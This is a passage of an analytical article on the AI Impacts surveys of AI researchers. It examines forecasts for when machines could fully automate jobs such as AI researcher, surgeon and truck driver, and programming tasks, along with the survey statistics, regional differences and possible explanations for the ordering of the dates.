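The single years without "about" or "roughly" are published figures. Grace and colleagues plotted the 2022 and 2023 dates for the four jobs on charts but didn't print the numbers, so those entries are rounded estimates based on the order of the points and the printed dates of nearby points.

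One chart orders the 2023 forecasts from earliest to latest. Truck driver falls between two tasks that, according to Grace and colleagues, respondents expected in 12 years, or about 2035. Retail salesperson comes slightly earlier. Surgeon and then AI researcher come near the end, just before full automation of labor (FAOL). The 2023 date for surgeon was later than the 2053 forecast in the 2016 survey, so the date for AI researcher must also be after 2053.

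Another chart is sorted by how far each date moved between 2022 and 2023. AI researcher comes between HLMI, whose date moved 13 years earlier, and FAOL, whose date moved 48 years earlier. The 2022 date for AI researcher was already earlier than the 2016 date, so the 2023 date is at least 13 years earlier than the 2016 date. The table therefore has an upper limit of about 2100.

The 2016 date is also an estimate, based on regional waits of 80, 109 and 124 years. An average of several groups' curves must reach 50% between the earliest and the latest group's dates. The three regions cover 83% of respondents, so the overall date was very probably between 2096 and 2140. Weighting the regions by their share of respondents gives 104 years, or 2120. The same calculation slightly overestimates the published waits for the other three jobs and FAOL, and correcting for this moves the AI researcher date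 to about 2115. That estimate could easily be off by a decade.

Grace and colleagues give the FAOL date from the 2016 survey as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table. The 2138 date matches the 122 years in the original results, and 2136 probably comes from the rounded figure of 120 years in the original abstract.

The papers give no aggregate date for the write-in last job, and one would be hard to interpret because respondents named different occupations. In 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance for this job was 100 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, twice as long as for AI researcher.

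### How the gap between the jobs changed

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI researcher moved earlier, while the dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon moved later. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in 11 years. In 2023, respondents expected it to take about 12 more years.

The gap between the forecasts for surgeon and AI researcher narrowed from roughly 60 years in 2016 to less than 50, and possibly much less, in 2023. The 2023 forecast was about 2100 at the latest for AI researcher and after 2053 for surgeon.

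The forecast date for FAOL moved less regularly. It became 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Some of that movement may be chance, particularly the change from 2016 to 2022, which is based on fewer answers. The 10% date for FAOL was 2036 in the 2016 survey, 2050 in the 2022 survey and 2037 in the 2023 survey, so the last was only a year later than the first.

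### The shift from 2022 to 2023

To check whether the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could be random, Grace and colleagues compared the number of years until a 50% chance given by respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing. These respondents had given that number directly, so the comparison doesn't depend on fitted curves.

| Question | Reduction in the wait (years) | Confidence interval | p-value |
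|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.041 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.0066 |
| Write-in last job | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | 0.026 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.0052 |

The forecast date for AI researcher moved earlier by about 22 years, a much larger shift than for any of the other three named jobs. But the interval around that estimate is wide, and a shift of 9 years would fit the data about as well as one of 35.

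The reductions are differences between trimmed means. To calculate a trimmed mean, analysts sort the answers, discard a fixed share from each end and average the rest. Suppose ten people answer 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 100 and 500 years and "never", which the analysts record as 100,000,000 years. The ordinary mean is about 10 million years because of the last answer. Discarding 20% from each end removes the two lowest and two highest answers, and the remaining six have a mean of 50 years.

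Trimming was particularly important for this comparison because the analysts recorded "never" differently in the two years. With ordinary means, this change alone could have made the forecasts seem to move millions of years later. After trimming, the number substituted for "never" has no effect as long as all the "never" answers fall within the discarded share.

The test, called Yuen's test, divides the difference between the two trimmed means by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample. For AI researcher the result is 3.72, which implies a standard error of about 5.9 years. A computer then resamples the answers many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a result that large. The p-value of 0.0066 means this would happen about 7 times in 1,000 if the two groups had the same trimmed mean.

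Grace and colleagues ran 39 of these tests, including 32 on individual tasks. With that many, about two would have a p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed, but 13 did. The general move toward earlier dates is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for surgeon, with a p-value just below 0.05, is much weaker evidence than the one for AI researcher. A standard correction for the six tests in the table lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and the p-values for AI researcher, retail salesperson and FAOL are still below it. With a correction for all 39 tests, none of the six would be below the threshold.

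The test compares waiting times, which would have shrunk by slightly more than a year between the surveys even if everyone had kept the same calendar date in mind. The date for AI researcher therefore moved earlier by closer to 21 years than 22. The wait for truck driver did not shrink, so in this framing its date moved about a year later. But in the aggregate forecast, which also includes the fixed-years answers, the date for truck driver was slightly earlier in the 2023 survey.

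OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and these systems may have changed researchers' expectations. They could write text and code but could not drive, which would fit the large shift for AI researcher and the lack of one for truck driver. The surveys did not include questions about respondents' reasons that could test this explanation. Long forecasts also have more room to fall, since a wait of 12 years cannot shrink by 22.

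### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

Two very different situations could produce much the same aggregate 50% date. In one, every researcher is unsure whether AI research will be automatable in 30 years or in 150. In the other, half of the researchers are confident that it will take about 30 years, and half are confident that it will take about 150.

Grace and colleagues show the spread of each forecast as a bar from the year when the aggregate reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%, but they do not print the two years for AI researcher. They describe the bars as an aggregate of participants' stated uncertainty. The bars also include disagreement between participants, because the aggregate averages individual curves that may differ widely.

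Ana and Ben, the two hypothetical respondents who gave the median answers of 2016, illustrate how the two combine.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's curve | Year 34 | Year 50 | Year 69 |
| Ben's curve | Year 78 | Year 121 | Year 178 |
| Average of the curves | Year 45 | Year 73 | Year 125 |

Ana and Ben are both unsure, Ben much more so than Ana. They also disagree so strongly that their ranges don't overlap. The averaged range, from year 45 to year 125, covers part of each person's range but doesn't describe either person's view.

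The variance, a standard measure of spread, makes it possible to separate the two sources. For an average of several people's curves,

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term on the right is people's own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. Ana's curve has a mean of 54.4 years and a variance of about 740, and Ben's has a mean of 136.2 years and a variance of about 6,180. The average of the two variances is about 3,460. Each mean is 40.9 years from the midpoint between them, so the means have a variance of 40.9², or about 1,670. Disagreement therefore accounts for about a third of the total variance of 5,130.

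This calculation would not work well on the real answers, because a single "never" would outweigh all the others. It would be better to take each person's 50% date and report the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of respondents. The papers do not include quartiles for AI researcher, but the team has posted the anonymized answers, so other researchers can calculate them.

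The other evidence suggests that researchers disagree widely. AI Impacts wrote of the 2016 survey that researchers' predictions "vary a lot", and described the 2023 respondents in similar terms. Adamczewski found that the 2023 answers on FAOL form two opposed camps, which is especially relevant because the same people gave the dates for AI researcher.

Respondents seem to have underestimated this disagreement. The surveys asked some of them how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. In 2016, more than half chose "not much". Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 44% of 671 respondents chose "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The surveys had no equivalent question about the occupation of AI researcher.

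If some respondents are confident of a date before 2050 and others of a date after 2150, at least one group is badly wrong, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the forecasts' accuracy. The average forecast may still be useful, but the spread is a reason not to treat it as the field's shared opinion.

### Why a larger sample narrowed the confidence band

The charts of the FAOL and HLMI forecasts include a 95% confidence band around the aggregate curve. The band is clearly thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn against taking it as a sign that researchers had come closer to agreement.

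A confidence band shows how precisely the survey has estimated the average view. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from the existing respondents, and each sample could include some people several times and leave others out. They then recalculated the average curve for each sample and plotted the range that contained the middle 95% of the results at each year.

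Similarly, the average height of 800 randomly chosen adults is a more precise estimate of the population's average than the average of 200, but the 800 adults are no more alike in height.

The same holds even when researchers disagree as much as possible. Suppose half of all researchers give a 0% chance that a job will be automatable by some year, and the other half give 100%. The average is 50%, with a standard error of 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of respondents.

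| Respondents | Standard error | Approximate 95% band around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 97 (FAOL, 2016) | 5.1 points | 40% to 60% |
| 202 (FAOL, 2022) | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
| 774 (FAOL, 2023) | 1.8 points | 46% to 54% |

In this example, the band shrinks by about half between 2022 and 2023, although nobody has changed their mind. The numbers of people who answered about AI researcher were roughly the same as in the example, so that forecast should have become more precise by a similar factor.

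A narrow range of probabilities can correspond to a wide range of dates. The 2023 forecast for FAOL rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, an average of about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, an error of 3.5 points in the probability would move the 50% date by about seven years. The real error is probably larger, because the curve flattens as it rises. The curve for AI researcher reaches 50% earlier, so its date may be somewhat more precise.

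The band also covers only the chance involved in who happened to answer, not bias from nonresponse or mistakes that the whole field shares.

### Dates by region in 2016

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also calculated the 50% dates separately for people who had been undergraduates in Europe, North America and Asia. The figures are in years from 2016.

| | Europe | North America | Asia |
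|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| FAOL | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

For AI researcher, the forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2096 in the European group, 2125 in the Asian group and 2140 in the North American group. People who had studied in Asia gave the earliest dates for the other three jobs and for FAOL, but their date for AI researcher was 29 years later than the European group's.

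The Asian group's figures also contradict each other. Its date for FAOL is almost five years earlier than its date for the automation of AI researcher, but FAOL cannot come first. Averaging could not cause this if each person's curves were consistent, because if every individual's curve for FAOL were lower, the average would be lower too. Either some respondents gave inconsistent answers, the curve fitting introduced the inconsistency, or slightly different people answered the two questions.

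The contradiction also appears outside the Asian group and in answers that don't depend on fitted curves. AI Impacts reports that among all respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time to a 50% chance was 100 years for the write-in last job and 90 years for FAOL. Some people apparently gave a date for all jobs without checking it against the date they had just given for one of the hardest to automate.

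The regional groups were very small, with an estimated 25 people in North America, 30 in Asia and 26 in Europe. Dividing each group between the two framings left 12 to 15 people per framing in each region.

Chance differences in that division could have moved the regional dates considerably. In a group of 26, a split between the two framings of 16 to 10 or more uneven happens about a third of the time. If everyone answered like Ana or Ben and each person's curve had equal weight, a group with 16 Anas and 10 Bens would have a 50% date at year 65, while a group with 10 Anas and 16 Bens would have one at year 83. The groups would appear to differ by 18 years without any difference in their beliefs. Real respondents' answers also vary within each framing, which adds noise.

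The gap of almost 44 years between Europe and North America is larger than that, but Grace and colleagues published no confidence intervals or significance tests for the regional job dates. The European group's early date for AI researcher may well be due to who happened to be in the group.

The evidence for a regional difference on HLMI is stronger. In 2016, the 68 respondents to that question who had studied in Asia gave a 50% date 30 years away, while the 64 who had studied in North America gave one 74 years away. The difference remained highly significant in a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and framing. Grace and colleagues found that the Asian group expected HLMI significantly sooner than the North American group in all three editions.

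The regional labels are approximate because they refer to where people had studied as undergraduates, which the team used as a stand-in for country of origin. Many of those who had studied in Asia were living elsewhere by the time of the survey. The later paper compares regions on HLMI and the effects of advanced AI but not on individual jobs, so there is no published check of the 2016 reversal for AI researcher against the much larger 2023 sample.

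## Programming and research tasks the surveys asked about instead

None of the job forecasts covers programmers, so readers have to infer their prospects from answers about individual tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys each included 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and the 2023 survey included 39. Six of the 39 involve writing software or doing machine learning research. One of the six, writing a short program in Python, appeared in all three surveys, and the other five were new in 2023.

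The surveys asked each respondent about four tasks chosen at random. Each task got about 250 answers in 2023, according to AI Impacts, and between 24 and 52 in 2016. The papers don't give the numbers for 2022, but 738 respondents answering four questions each would have produced about 90 answers per task.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, regardless of whether any lab would choose to.

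A task can therefore be feasible before any machine can do it. If a rich lab could build a laundry-folding robot by working on it from January to November, folding laundry is already feasible in January, even if the lab never starts. The gap between a task becoming feasible and a lab demonstrating it can be almost a year if the lab starts immediately, and much longer if no lab does.

The test for jobs is stricter in most respects.

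| | Feasible (tasks) | Fully automatable (jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to build the machine | One of the best-resourced labs, in under a year | Not specified |
| Required quality | Whatever the task description sets | Better than human workers |
| Cost | No limit except the lab's resources | Cheaper than human workers |
| Human help | Depends on the task description | None |
| Actual use | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

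Cost makes the largest difference. Suppose a lab could spend $50 million on a system that builds online shops, using $100,000 of computing for each one. The task would be feasible. But if a human developer charges $20,000 for the same shop, the system fails the test for jobs even on this one part of the developer's work.

Most of the task descriptions also do not specify how often the machine must succeed. One mathematics task requires it to prove publishable theorems "routinely", but the programming tasks contain no such word. A respondent could reasonably have counted a system that succeeds once in five attempts as able to do a programming task, though that would be too unreliable for a programmer's job.

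### Writing a sorting program in Python

The Python task is to write concise, efficient and readable code for simple algorithms like quicksort. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, moving smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and then sorting each side the same way. The system gets only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort.

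The task description requires the system to write a Python program that sorts lists, and being able to sort lists is not enough. A separate task was learning to sort lists much longer than any in the training data. In 2016, respondents expected AI to do this in 6.2 years and to write the Python program in 8.2 years, or around the second half of 2024.

In 2016, a system doing this task would have had to work out a method from examples and then write it as a program. A language model trained on much of the internet may simply reproduce quicksort, which appears many times in its training data. It is unclear from the description whether that counts, because "given only" could restrict just what the request contains or also what the system has learned beforehand.

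The 2016 date comes from 36 answers, about 18 in each framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, AI Impacts published median answers of 3, 10 and 20 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the fixed-years framing, the medians were a 50%, 79% and 90% chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups therefore gave a 50% chance at ten years, but at 20 years one gave 90% and the other 79%. The aggregate forecast reaches 50% somewhat earlier than either median, probably because people who were confident of an early date raise the average probability.

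The date is imprecise because it is based on only 36 answers. In the worst case, where half the respondents said 0% and half said 100%, the 95% confidence interval around a 50% chance would extend about 16 percentage points in each direction. The median answer rose from 10% for year 3 to 50% for year 10, or about 6 points a year, so an error of 16 points would move the date by nearly three years.

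In the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to write the Python program before it could do any of the other 38 tasks. Grace and colleagues show the date only on a chart, where it comes before the date for a task expected by 2028. They kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI systems could already do it.

The Python task is the only one of the six for which a shift between 2022 and 2023 can be measured. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the trimmed mean of the number of years until AI has a 50% chance of being able to do the task fell by 2.5, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.7 years to a rise of 0.7 years. The evidence for a shift is weak (p = 0.077). After accounting for the time between the surveys, the expected date moved earlier by little more than a year.

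In the aggregate forecasts, which include both framings, the 50% date also moved earlier, by an average of 1.0 year across the 32 repeated tasks. The Python task was among those that moved most. The added conferences probably explain little of this shift, because in 2023 the date for the Python task differed by only 0.4 years between respondents from the original conferences and those from the new ones.

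The change since 2016 is harder to establish. Grace and colleagues report that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in 2016, but these seem to be the 18 tasks plotted in the 2016 paper, and the Python task was not one of them.

### The tasks added in 2023

The five new tasks are much closer to paid work than writing a sorting program is. In each description, the system gets no further human input after its initial instructions, a condition similar to "unaided" in the definition for jobs.

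| Task | What the system receives | When the forecast reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that processes payments | A set of specifications | By 2028 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | A one-sentence description | By 2028 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project | A one-sentence description | By 2033 |
| Replicate a machine learning study | The published study | 12 years (about 2035) |
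| Run a machine learning study and write the paper | A one-sentence research question | 19 years (about 2042) |

Building the payment site is the survey task closest to an ordinary commercial programming project. The system has to build the pages customers see, the server software, and a secure connection for payments, all from scratch. Grace and colleagues list it among the "very economically valuable" tasks that respondents expected AI to be able to do within ten years.

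In one task, an AI system has to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on data chosen for a particular purpose. The model's score on a benchmark fixed in advance has to improve, but any improvement is enough, so the standard is fairly low. Grace and colleagues treat the task as an example of AI contributing to its own progress.

The security task requires an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, but the flaw can be of any severity and the project's maintainers don't have to accept the patch. Respondents still expected AI to do this task later than any of the other 32 tasks they thought would be feasible within ten years. This may be because finding a flaw in a popular project means reading a lot of code that many people have already checked, while a payment site follows a familiar pattern. The papers do not report respondents'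 reasons.

Replicating a study and producing a new one were among only six tasks that respondents thought AI would need more than ten years to become able to do. The replication has to meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results. The new study has to help answer the research question, and the paper has to be good enough that a leading machine learning conference could accept it. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, two years before one could write such a paper.

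Much of the work of producing a study is writing software, so the two research tasks involve a good deal of programming. But research code often has to run only until the paper is finished, so an AI's ability to write it is weak evidence that the AI could write software a company will depend on for ten years.

### What software developers do that no task covered

The payment site task starts with specifications, but working out what to build is often a large part of a developer's project. A shop owner who asks for "a simple checkout page" may not have thought about refunds, sales tax in other countries, or a customer who pays twice by accident. The developer has to notice these gaps, ask about them, and sometimes persuade the owner that a feature isn't worth its cost.

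The site is also new, whereas many developers spend most of their time on existing systems. They have to change one part without breaking others, move data to a new database while customers are still using the old one, and work out why a previous developer did something strange. The security task comes closest, since it involves a large existing project. However, the AI may choose whichever flaw is easiest to find, while a maintainer has to deal with the specific bug users are reporting.

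None of the tasks includes work after delivery. If the payment site starts charging customers twice, a developer may have to find the cause, limit the damage and explain to the owner what happened. The definition for jobs excludes aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself. That could exclude serving as the person the owner blames, but it would not exclude diagnosing and repairing the fault.

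Other parts of the job are missing too, such as reviewing colleagues' code, estimating how long a project will take, and training new staff. The answers to the task questions don't show whether respondents thought a machine able to build the payment site could also do all of these, or that the rest of the job would take another fifty years to automate.

### Why the answers give no date for programmers

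In its notes on the 2016 results, AI Impacts warned about this kind of inference, because AI should be able to do narrow tasks much earlier than occupations with similar names. For example, respondents gave a date for the task of "math research". According to the notes, the date for the occupation of "math researcher", which the survey didn't ask about, should be later.

In the 2023 survey, respondents expected a machine to write a publishable machine learning paper by about 2042. Their date for the job of AI researcher was somewhere between about 2055 and 2100, or roughly 13 to 58 years later.

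Adding the same gap to the date for the payment site would not give a reliable date for programmers, because nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the rest of a researcher's work, how much from the stricter test for jobs, and how much from the way people respond to the word "occupation". The payment site may also cover a smaller or larger share of a developer's work than a paper does of a researcher's.

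In 2023, by a rough calculation, about 80 of the people who gave dates for the job of AI researcher were also asked about the task of writing a paper. The survey papers do not compare the two dates given by the same people, but the posted answers should make this possible, which would at least remove differences between groups.

Even a forecast for every task in a programmer's job would not be enough to work out when machines could do the whole job. Suppose the job consists of ten tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being feasible by 2033. If the same breakthrough would make all ten feasible, the chance that machines can do the whole job by then is also 90%. If the tasks are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If no two tasks can both remain infeasible, the ten 10% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the chance that machines can do the whole job is zero. Respondents forecast each task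 separately, so their answers don't distinguish between these cases.

A job cannot become fully automatable before its essential tasks are feasible, so if building something like the payment site is essential to a developer's job, the job's date should be no earlier than the site's. The job's date should also be no later than the date for FAOL, 2116. These limits leave a range from the late 2020s to the early twenty-second century.

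Respondents gave HLMI, which covers every task, a 50% chance by 2047. If a programmer's job is simply a collection of tasks, 2047 should be the latest date for it too. That limit is 69 years earlier than the one that applies if programming counts as an occupation, and respondents gave no dates for programming itself.

Even the date for a programming task is not a reliable lower limit for a job, because the forecasts are inconsistent with one another. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI in 24 years, but they expected machines to take 27 years to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Human mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so the "every task" that HLMI requires should include solving them.

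In its notes on the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also said it was unclear whether respondents answer the task questions more as they answer the question about HLMI or more as they answer the questions about occupations. Those two approaches produced dates decades apart, so knowing which one respondents follow would matter more for a forecast about programmers than any detail of the payment site.

The surveys provide no evidence about whether AI could replace programmers before AI researchers, so the date for AI researchers can't be used to infer one for programmers. AI researchers write software, which might suggest that programmers would be automatable first, but a machine could conceivably become good at designing and running experiments while still doing poorly at maintaining a bank's forty-year-old payment system.

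### Programmers among the write-in answers

Respondents could also name a programming job as one of the last to become fully automatable, and some probably did. In 2023, the largest group of write-in answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", a category from O*NET, a US database of occupations. This category is too broad to show how many people named programmers, because it covers software developers and computer programmers as well as mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists who do research. An answer of "AI researcher" could plausibly have ended up there too.

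Grace and colleagues publish totals only for these broad categories, not for individual job titles. They have posted the anonymized data, and if the file includes the original wording of the answers, it would be simple to count titles such as "programmer" and "software engineer".

Such a count would show how many respondents thought programming was unusually hard to automate. It would not provide a fair date for when the job could be automated, because only people who expected programming to be among the last occupations automated would have given one. Someone who expected programmers to be automatable within ten years would have named a different job, so the data would not include their date for programmers.

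## Why AI researcher came last

AI researcher came last among the four jobs that the surveys named, but respondents expected some other jobs to take longer. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait for the job that respondents wrote in as the last to be automated was twice as long as for AI researcher. In every edition, respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later than the automation of AI researcher.

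The surveys had no question about why AI researcher would come after the other three jobs. Some respondents in 2016 could comment on what they had considered, but the survey papers do not report these comments. Every explanation is therefore an inference from the wording of the questions and the pattern of the dates.

### An earlier date for every task

HLMI presumably covers every task in AI research, so it should come no earlier than the automation of that job. Yet in the 2016 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, while the date for AI researcher was roughly 2115. In the 2023 survey, surgeon and AI researcher both still came after HLMI.

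Each person got either the HLMI question or the job questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But the team assigned people at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same beliefs. In 2023, the HLMI group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. The job group's chance of FAOL by then was probably between 15% and 25%, judging by the dates in the table below. With groups of 1,714 and 774 people, the standard error of the difference is at most about two percentage points, so chance variation is far too small to explain the gap.

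| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap at 10% | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts is much wider at the 50% level than at the 10% level, but the ratio between the two waits is fairly steady. In 2023, the wait for FAOL was 3.5 times the wait for HLMI at the 10% level (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times at the 50% level (93 years against 24). The ratios were about 4.0 and 3.7 in 2022, and 2.2 and 2.7 in 2016. People who got the job questions seem to have imagined the whole process running more slowly. If they had imagined the same process as the HLMI group plus a fixed delay, the gap would be about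 equal at both levels.

For AI researcher, the size of the conflict depends heavily on the framing, and most of it comes from the people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities framing in 2016, the median wait for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for AI researcher, and a slightly different reading of the question could easily produce that ten-year difference. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%, while the median chance for AI researcher within 50 years was only 10%.

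Two other results from 2023 make the date for AI researcher look late. One is the 19-year forecast for writing a publishable machine learning paper. The other is a rough projection based on how long respondents had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance they thought the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would get a projection of 5 / 0.25 = 20 years. The median projection was also 19 years, which is probably too long, since 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time and only 17% in the first half. But the projection is about what AI can do in an area such as speech recognition, and a machine that transcribes speech as well as a person cannot necessarily do research on speech recognition.

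### The order of the questions

Respondents probably saw AI researcher last of the four jobs. After giving dates for the other three, they may have felt that the fourth should take longer, or they may have saved the latest date for the end.

Respondents did not simply give a later date for each successive job in the grid. Retail salesperson came after surgeon, but respondents in all three editions expected it to be automatable sooner, by 22 years in 2016. The gap between surgeon and AI researcher in 2016 was roughly 60 years, which seems far too large for order alone to explain. Order could still have had a smaller effect.

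The ranking's recurrence in 2022 and 2023 does not count against an order effect, because AI Impacts kept almost all of the questions identical.

Question order may have had more influence on FAOL. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific jobs could have changed what people expected for all jobs. Respondents in the job group had just tried to think of one of the last jobs to be automated, and they could not consistently give FAOL an earlier date than that job. Nothing prompted the HLMI group to look for the hardest task. However, the AI researcher row came before the write-in question, so this search probably doesn't explain why AI researcher got a later date than HLMI.

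### Jobs as more than sets of tasks

Grace and colleagues find the gap between HLMI and FAOL surprising because they think of an occupation as a complex task or a collection of tasks. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something narrower, such as a piece of work with clear instructions and a recognizable end. Most of the 39 tasks elsewhere in the survey are of this kind.

A job also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing. In the paper-writing task, the machine gets its research question in one sentence. A human researcher has to find the question, recognize if it turns out to be a bad one, and then decide whether any of the work is worth keeping. If respondents left such decisions out of "every task" but counted them as part of "AI researcher", they could expect HLMI before the automation of AI researchers without seeing any contradiction.

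The forecast for surgeon partly supports this explanation. In 2023 it also came after HLMI, and hardly any respondents can have been surgeons, so at least some of the lateness is not due to people judging their own work. The forecast for truck driver was about 12 years, so the word "occupation" did not add decades to every date, perhaps because respondents thought of truck driving as essentially one task.

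The 19-year forecast for writing a paper also fits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents could have given a later date for the job of AI researcher only because the test for jobs is stricter.

The main difficulty with this explanation is the wording of the HLMI question. Machines have to do "every task" better than people, and choosing a research question is a task people do at work. For the explanation to hold, respondents would have had to read "every task" quite loosely.

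### Adoption, disruption and physical work

Several possible reasons for the gap between HLMI and FAOL do little to explain why AI researcher came after surgeon.

One explanation is that respondents may have estimated when automation would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible. Grace and colleagues considered this possible because of their experience testing the questions. In those tests, Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake. It describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question ruled out that reading.

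But if respondents had been giving dates for adoption, they should have put surgeon later relative to AI researcher. A machine that operates on patients would need approval from regulators, and hospitals would worry about lawsuits. An AI laboratory could start using an automated researcher the day it was ready, without anyone's permission, and its managers would already be enthusiastic about AI. The steady ratio between the waits for HLMI and FAOL is also hard to reconcile with an adoption delay of roughly fixed length.

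The risk of disruption is another possible explanation, because only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without a major setback, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose everyone believed in a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 if science continues, and the job group lowered this to 20% to allow for wars and other disasters. They would have needed to believe in a 60% chance that a disaster would prevent automation that was otherwise on course, since 50% × 40% = 20%. The surveys did not ask about that chance, but 60% within 24 years would be extraordinarily pessimistic. A risk of disruption also delays late dates more than early ones, so it could widen an existing gap between surgeon and AI researcher but would not create one.

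Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations. That would help explain the dates for surgeon and FAOL, but it would make the date for AI researcher more puzzling, because AI research is almost entirely desk work. Even if the HLMI group had only mental tasks in mind, machines that could do all mental tasks could also do AI research.

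### The jobs that respondents wrote in

Of all the survey data, the write-in answers come closest to showing what respondents found hard to automate. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into O\*NET's broad categories and published the five largest.

| Category | Answers | Examples of occupations in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 | Software developer, mathematician, computer scientist |
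| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 | Biologist, physicist, economist |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 | Surgeon, psychiatrist, nurse |
| Management | 49 | Chief executive |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 | Writer, actor, athlete |

The examples illustrate the categories and are not quotes from respondents. The five categories contain 312 answers. If about as many people named a job as gave dates for FAOL (774), the largest category had only about 12% of the answers and all five together about 40%. Respondents did not agree on which kind of work would be automated last.

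The question came right after the grid, so some people may have written "surgeon" or "AI researcher" because they had just seen the words. That could have inflated the first and third categories.

### Knowledge of one's own work, or pride in it

AI researchers know in detail how much can go wrong in their work. A mistake in the data can ruin an experiment, or a promising result can disappear when someone repeats it with different settings. They are less likely to know how a good salesperson calms an angry customer or spots a shoplifter, and may think of the job as finding products and taking payment. So they could have underestimated how hard the other three jobs are to automate, rather than overestimated how hard their own is.

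The HLMI results fit this idea if people think about a job's difficulties only when the job is named. The HLMI group were also AI researchers, and "every task" included their own work, yet they gave much earlier dates. Perhaps "every task" made them think of AI progress in general, while "AI researcher" made the job group think of their own recent failed experiments.

Familiarity does not always lead to late dates, however. When respondents judged progress in their own area of AI, the median projection was only 19 years. They may be optimistic about the systems they build and still doubt that those systems could replace AI researchers.

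Pride would produce much the same ranking. People may not want to believe that a machine could do what they spent years learning, especially if the work brings them status. But the write-in answers are evidence against strong pride. Respondents could name AI researcher as one of the last jobs, and such answers would probably fall under "Computer and Mathematical", which had only about an eighth of the total. The median answers in 2016 also imply that respondents expected other people's jobs to last twice as long as their own. People who could not bear the thought of a machine taking over their work would be unlikely to expect that.

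A milder kind of pride could still have led respondents to give a somewhat later date. Its effect is hard to separate from that of their knowledge because they all had both.

### Research and originality

Respondents may also have thought that research needs a kind of originality that machines would take a long time to acquire. The task forecasts partly support this, since all but one of the six tasks that respondents in 2023 expected to take more than ten years resemble research. The exception is the house wiring. The other five are the two machine learning studies, the famous open problem in mathematics, working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years) and proving new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years).

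Respondents do not seem to have seen originality in general as the obstacle, since they expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel and a top-40 song within ten years, and the arts came only fifth among the write-in categories. They seem to have been more impressed by originality when someone could check whether the result was correct. Healthcare and management came third and fourth, which suggests that many respondents were thinking of something else, such as responsibility for other people.

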